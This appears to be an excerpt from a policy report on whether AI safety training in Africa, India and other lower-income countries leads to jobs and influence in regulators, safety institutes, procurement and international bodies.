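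If people keep this advantage, training will be most useful when it develops judgement about which risks matter and whether a proposed solution addresses those risks. A short course may not be enough, since good judgement usually takes experience. Someone who already knows how fraud works in Lagos or how nurses use software in Manila has some of that experience, and could learn to direct AI agents faster than a new graduate could learn both the subject and how to direct the agents.

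Automated research also gives a larger advantage to whoever has the most chips, because a lab with more chips can run more AI agents to do research. The Cape Town fellowship's small computing budget limits how many agents its fellows can run. A donor who expects research to be automated soon may do more for safety by giving existing fellows more computing power than by paying for extra places.

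## Whether training reaches assurance bodies and governments

Few people trained in lower-income countries will direct AI agents at a frontier lab, but many more could test the software a hospital buys, investigate complaints for a data protection authority or draft a ministry's rules. They will make AI safer in their own countries only if a public body or testing firm employs them and acts on what they find.

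### What African governments have done

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that 11 of the 41 African countries in the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, or 26.8 per cent, were active on "safety, accuracy and reliability". The index covers 19 subjects in 138 countries. Its researchers counted a country as active if they found at least one of three kinds of evidence: government policies or laws, other government action, or work by outside groups such as charities and universities.

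A country could pass without employing any testers. Kenya was the only one with all three kinds of evidence, and its policy was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy and more research on making AI reliable. A country could also pass because of a charity's work, even if its government had done nothing. But the data stop in November 2023, so they miss later steps such as the policy framework South Africa published for comment in 2024. Many governments also had general laws that officials could apply to AI. Of Africa's 54 countries, 36 had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

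In August 2025 no African country had an AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues proposed creating one for the whole continent, along with four other measures:

- legal safeguards based on human rights, especially for the people most exposed to harm from AI
- public education about AI, for everyone from schoolchildren to policymakers
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
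- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, lasting at least ten years.

The institute would probably do the most for trainees' job prospects. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and help governments write policy. It would also need computing power, because African groups have too little to run complex automated tests on frontier models. Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, who co-wrote the paper, now lead the African safety hub in Cape Town, so they stand to benefit from more funding for this kind of work.

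Adams also runs the Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank that produces the index. The Center redesigned the index for the second edition in July 2026, so the new scores can't show whether the 26.8 per cent has risen. The new edition does score having a policy separately from carrying it out. According to the Center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, African governments have put about 66 per cent of their policies on AI, labour and skills into practice, but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability.

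Governments therefore seem to find it easier to train people than to supervise AI. A course needs a teacher and a budget, but supervision also needs legal powers and a willingness to confront companies or other ministries. African charities and campaign groups also run more projects to raise awareness and build skills than to hold anyone to account. A donor who pays for another course may be supporting the kind of work that Africa already does best.

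### Institutes in India and Kenya

India announced a safety institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities and companies join a central hub and take on projects. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported in March that the institute was at work and that tools were in development. But in October, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one.

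Both could be right, because a government can pay universities for a dozen projects on bias and deepfakes and still have no team that could examine a new frontier model before its release. This matters to trainees because a university project may offer a two-year research post, while a central testing body could offer a career and some authority over companies. The IndiaAI Mission, which houses the institute, was also slow to spend its money. According to figures from Takshashila Institution, it spent only 192 million rupees in the 2024–25 financial year out of 103 billion planned over five years, although its later budgets were much larger.

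India has also been slow to decide what such a body should enforce. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes a renewed debate, after several incidents, over binding oversight and independent testing. On 8 October the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the paper was still overdue in December, and that the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models. Officials who understand AI testing could help write new rules, but they can't enforce them until the government decides what the rules are.

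Kenya joined the international network of safety institutes before it had an institute of its own. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members have tested models together. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in February 2026 that Kenya was the only member from the Global South. Membership lets Kenyan officials learn how other governments test AI and argue for tests that suit African users. But those lessons are useful only if someone in Kenya has the time and skill to apply them. If Kenya acts on the 2024 recommendation to create an institute, it will need testers, and five good ones could make up most of the team.

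### Four routes into policy

AI Safety Asia, the non-profit that trains officials, planned a pilot fellowship and reports how many governance professionals it has engaged. Neither the plan nor the total measures what officials did differently afterwards. The organisers could find out by asking each fellow to bring a document from work, such as a tender or an inspection checklist, and reviewing the current version a year later. If a ministry now asks suppliers for test results because a fellow rewrote its tender, the fellowship has changed practice.

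The Global Center on AI Governance teaches a wider range of people. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes certificate courses at three South African universities and puts the number of researchers, policymakers and innovators trained at more than 150. The Center planned a free online course for 200 people and enrolled more than 1,000. It also runs a network of policymakers from five African countries, Indonesia and India, who met privately in New Delhi in February 2026 to discuss AI regulation and safety.

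The Center has delivered a good deal of training, but its highlights for the year are courses, publications, citations, talks and appointments, with no new law or regulator's decision among them. Its training playbook for data protection authorities, which it piloted for South Africa's Information Regulator in 2025, is closer to changing practice. The playbook would improve safety if, for example, the regulator's staff used it to demand a proper risk assessment from a company and then made the company fix the problems it found.

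Google commissioned the Center's training materials for African data protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google. The materials may still be useful, because the authorities may have little money for training and an international company benefits when regulators apply similar rules predictably. But a company has less reason to pay for lessons on how to investigate or fine it. Someone independent of Google and the Center could check whether the materials cover enforcement as thoroughly as paperwork.

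The Cape Town hub, which the Center runs with the University of Cape Town, is newer. It launched on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Canada's development research agency, IDRC, funds the hub with the British foreign ministry and describes it as the first lab in its African AI network to specialise in policy and governance. The university says the hub's outcomes include training for at least 20 researchers and "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries. It doesn't name the countries or the policies, so these look more like targets than results. The hub has started some of its research, including work with community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls.

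The hub is a university centre, so it can publish a worrying test result but cannot order a company to withdraw a product. Its effect on safety will depend on whether regulators ask for its help or hire the people it trains.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of 15 organisations, launched in New Delhi in February 2026. Its founders believe that many poorer countries are unlikely to get their own safety institutes soon, and that independent groups can do some of the work in the meantime. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), at its launch the network planned five projects for its first year: tests in several languages, a classification of AI harms related to gender, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and an assessment of AI tools for health workers. The purchasing guidelines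 are the most direct route to changing practice, because a ministry could copy them into its contracts.

At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, warned that several similar networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. Such efforts already overlap in Africa, where the Global Center co-leads the Cape Town hub, helped found the network and runs the policymakers' group. As with the safety courses, several programmes could each count the same person.

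South Africa has more of this training than most African countries, but expertise in its universities has not always reached the government. According to iAfrica, the government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after the draft was found to contain academic and legal references that AI had made up. Graduates of the courses may have had no part in the draft, so this doesn't show that the courses failed. Anyone with library access could have caught the mistake in a few hours, so the government may have needed a better checking procedure more than it needed AI experts. In Zimbabwe, people who finish a governance course can't yet apply to work at the several new AI bodies proposed in the country's 2026 strategy, because none is operating.

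### Jobs in assurance

Some supporters hope that Asian governments without much computing power will specialise in verification and accreditation. Verification means checking whether a company's statements about its AI system are true. Accreditation means deciding which testing firms other people can trust. An accreditor might inspect a firm's methods and records, then give it a system with known faults and see how many the firm finds. This takes skilled staff but not a large data centre. A country could therefore accredit the firms that test hospital software long before it could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

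The idea is plausible, but few governments seem ready for it. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, used public information to rate 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). It found that a little over 40 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for independent verification. Fewer than 40 per cent had them for red-teaming and safety audits, and fewer than 30 per cent for recognising one another's certificates and settling cross-border disputes. Thirteen of the 24 countries were rich, and only three were in the World Bank's lower-middle-income or low-income groups, so the results are weak evidence about most poor countries. A government can also have an arrangement on paper that employs very few people.

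The number of assurance jobs depends heavily on what the law requires. Suppose a health ministry makes 60 hospitals have their diagnostic software audited every year, and each audit takes one person two weeks. The audits would take 120 weeks a year, enough work for nearly three full-time auditors. If audits are voluntary and only five hospitals want one, the work shrinks to ten weeks, and a graduate who trained as an auditor will have to find other work. At the New Delhi launch, Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

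The Global Center's index suggests that few African rules could create this demand. It records 170 cases in which an African government has a policy on a subject the index covers, but only about 36 of these policies (21 per cent) are legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that five countries, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria, have recently adopted measures on AI safety. It also reports that many governments lack specialists who can assess AI systems and check that companies comply, which slows enforcement even where rules exist.

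A shortage of specialists justifies training more only if someone will pay them. A regulator may badly need three auditors and have no budget for any. Governments may also hesitate to pass rules they can't enforce, and without those rules students may hesitate to learn the skills needed to enforce them. A donor could address both problems by paying graduates' salaries for a year or two inside a regulator, on condition that the regulator creates permanent posts if the work proves useful. The Horizon fellowship does something similar in the United States. This would cost more per person than a short course, but it would place at least some graduates in a public body.

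### Seats on international bodies

Vukosi Marivate, a co-founder of the Deep Learning Indaba, sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The seat gives an African researcher access to a group that advises the world's governments on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Evidence of influence would be something in the panel's reports that Marivate had argued for and that a government then acted on. The panel is too new for much of that evidence to exist.

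Marivate's seat on the panel is also weak evidence for training, because he helped to create the Indaba and was not one of its students. His appointment reflects the standing of its organisers more than the success of its courses. A former student who later joined the panel's staff or advised a national delegation would be better evidence.

Similarly, the Global Center counts 16 staff appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts. Some could affect policy, such as places on a UN-backed working group on making countries' AI rules compatible, but others are honorary lectureships. Adams has also become a research professor at Cambridge, and the Center's executive director, Fola Adeleke, has joined a business school in Canada. Both still lead the Center, but their careers show how international recognition can bring African researchers both a bigger audience and a job abroad.

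### What a country without a frontier lab can enforce

A sceptic can accept that training will reach governments and still doubt that it will reduce the largest risks. If Kenya told a frontier lab to change how it trains its models, the lab could stop serving Kenya and lose very little revenue. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a broader version of this point, arguing that rules made by individual countries or regions "struggle to impose effective constraints" because data and models cross borders easily.

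In July 2026 even India's government was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful model to find weaknesses in their software. According to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), India wanted to test the security of its critical digital infrastructure. Better training would help Indian officials use the model well, but it would not give them access.

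Supporters reply that governments control much of what happens to AI within their borders, starting with what they buy. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group Digital Futures Lab and presented the Global South Network at its launch, called procurement "a really important lever". A health ministry that wants a chatbot for midwives, for example, can require the supplier to pass a test in local languages before being paid, and to report serious errors afterwards. Such a test might catch a problem described by Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates word for word as "thrown away water", and a model that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

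The ministry needs someone to write the test and judge the results, so training clearly matters here. But the contract covers only what the ministry buys, so it does not protect a patient who asks a free chatbot on her phone. A small order also may not persuade a frontier lab to change the underlying model. The supplier could still add a filter or choose a different model, which may be enough for the midwives. Several ministries that agreed on the same test would have more influence over suppliers than one acting alone.

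Governments can also decide, without any lab's consent, whether their police may use facial recognition or their courts may use software to assess defendants. This power helps only if they want to protect people. The Global Center found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of 135 countries. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Uganda, where police said the technology had helped them track down more than 836 suspects. They also say that Nigeria's government asked Twitter in 2022 for access that would let it delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile. Nigeria was willing to press a foreign technology company, but it was trying to silence critics. A well-trained official in such a government could make surveillance more effective, so a programme should consider which agency its students work for and whether that agency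 answers to a court or parliament.

Lower-income countries have more influence when they act together. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, which set up the scientific panel and a yearly discussion of AI rules. The African Union forum that Segun and colleagues propose would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of 55 member states. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) recommends that the African Union take part in UN talks on lethal weapons. One knowledgeable diplomat can represent a whole country there, so a course for a few dozen diplomats could matter more than its size suggests. But a General Assembly resolution does not bind a company, and the countries where the labs are based can refuse to enforce it.

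India used diplomacy to obtain commitments from major AI companies at its AI summit in February 2026. The companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of how well the models work in different languages. Abhishek Singh, who helps lead India's AI programme, said the new network should help make sure the companies comply, which would give trained researchers in Chennai or Nairobi specific commitments to check. The commitments could help governments find out where AI is failing their citizens, but they do not limit how powerful the next model will be.
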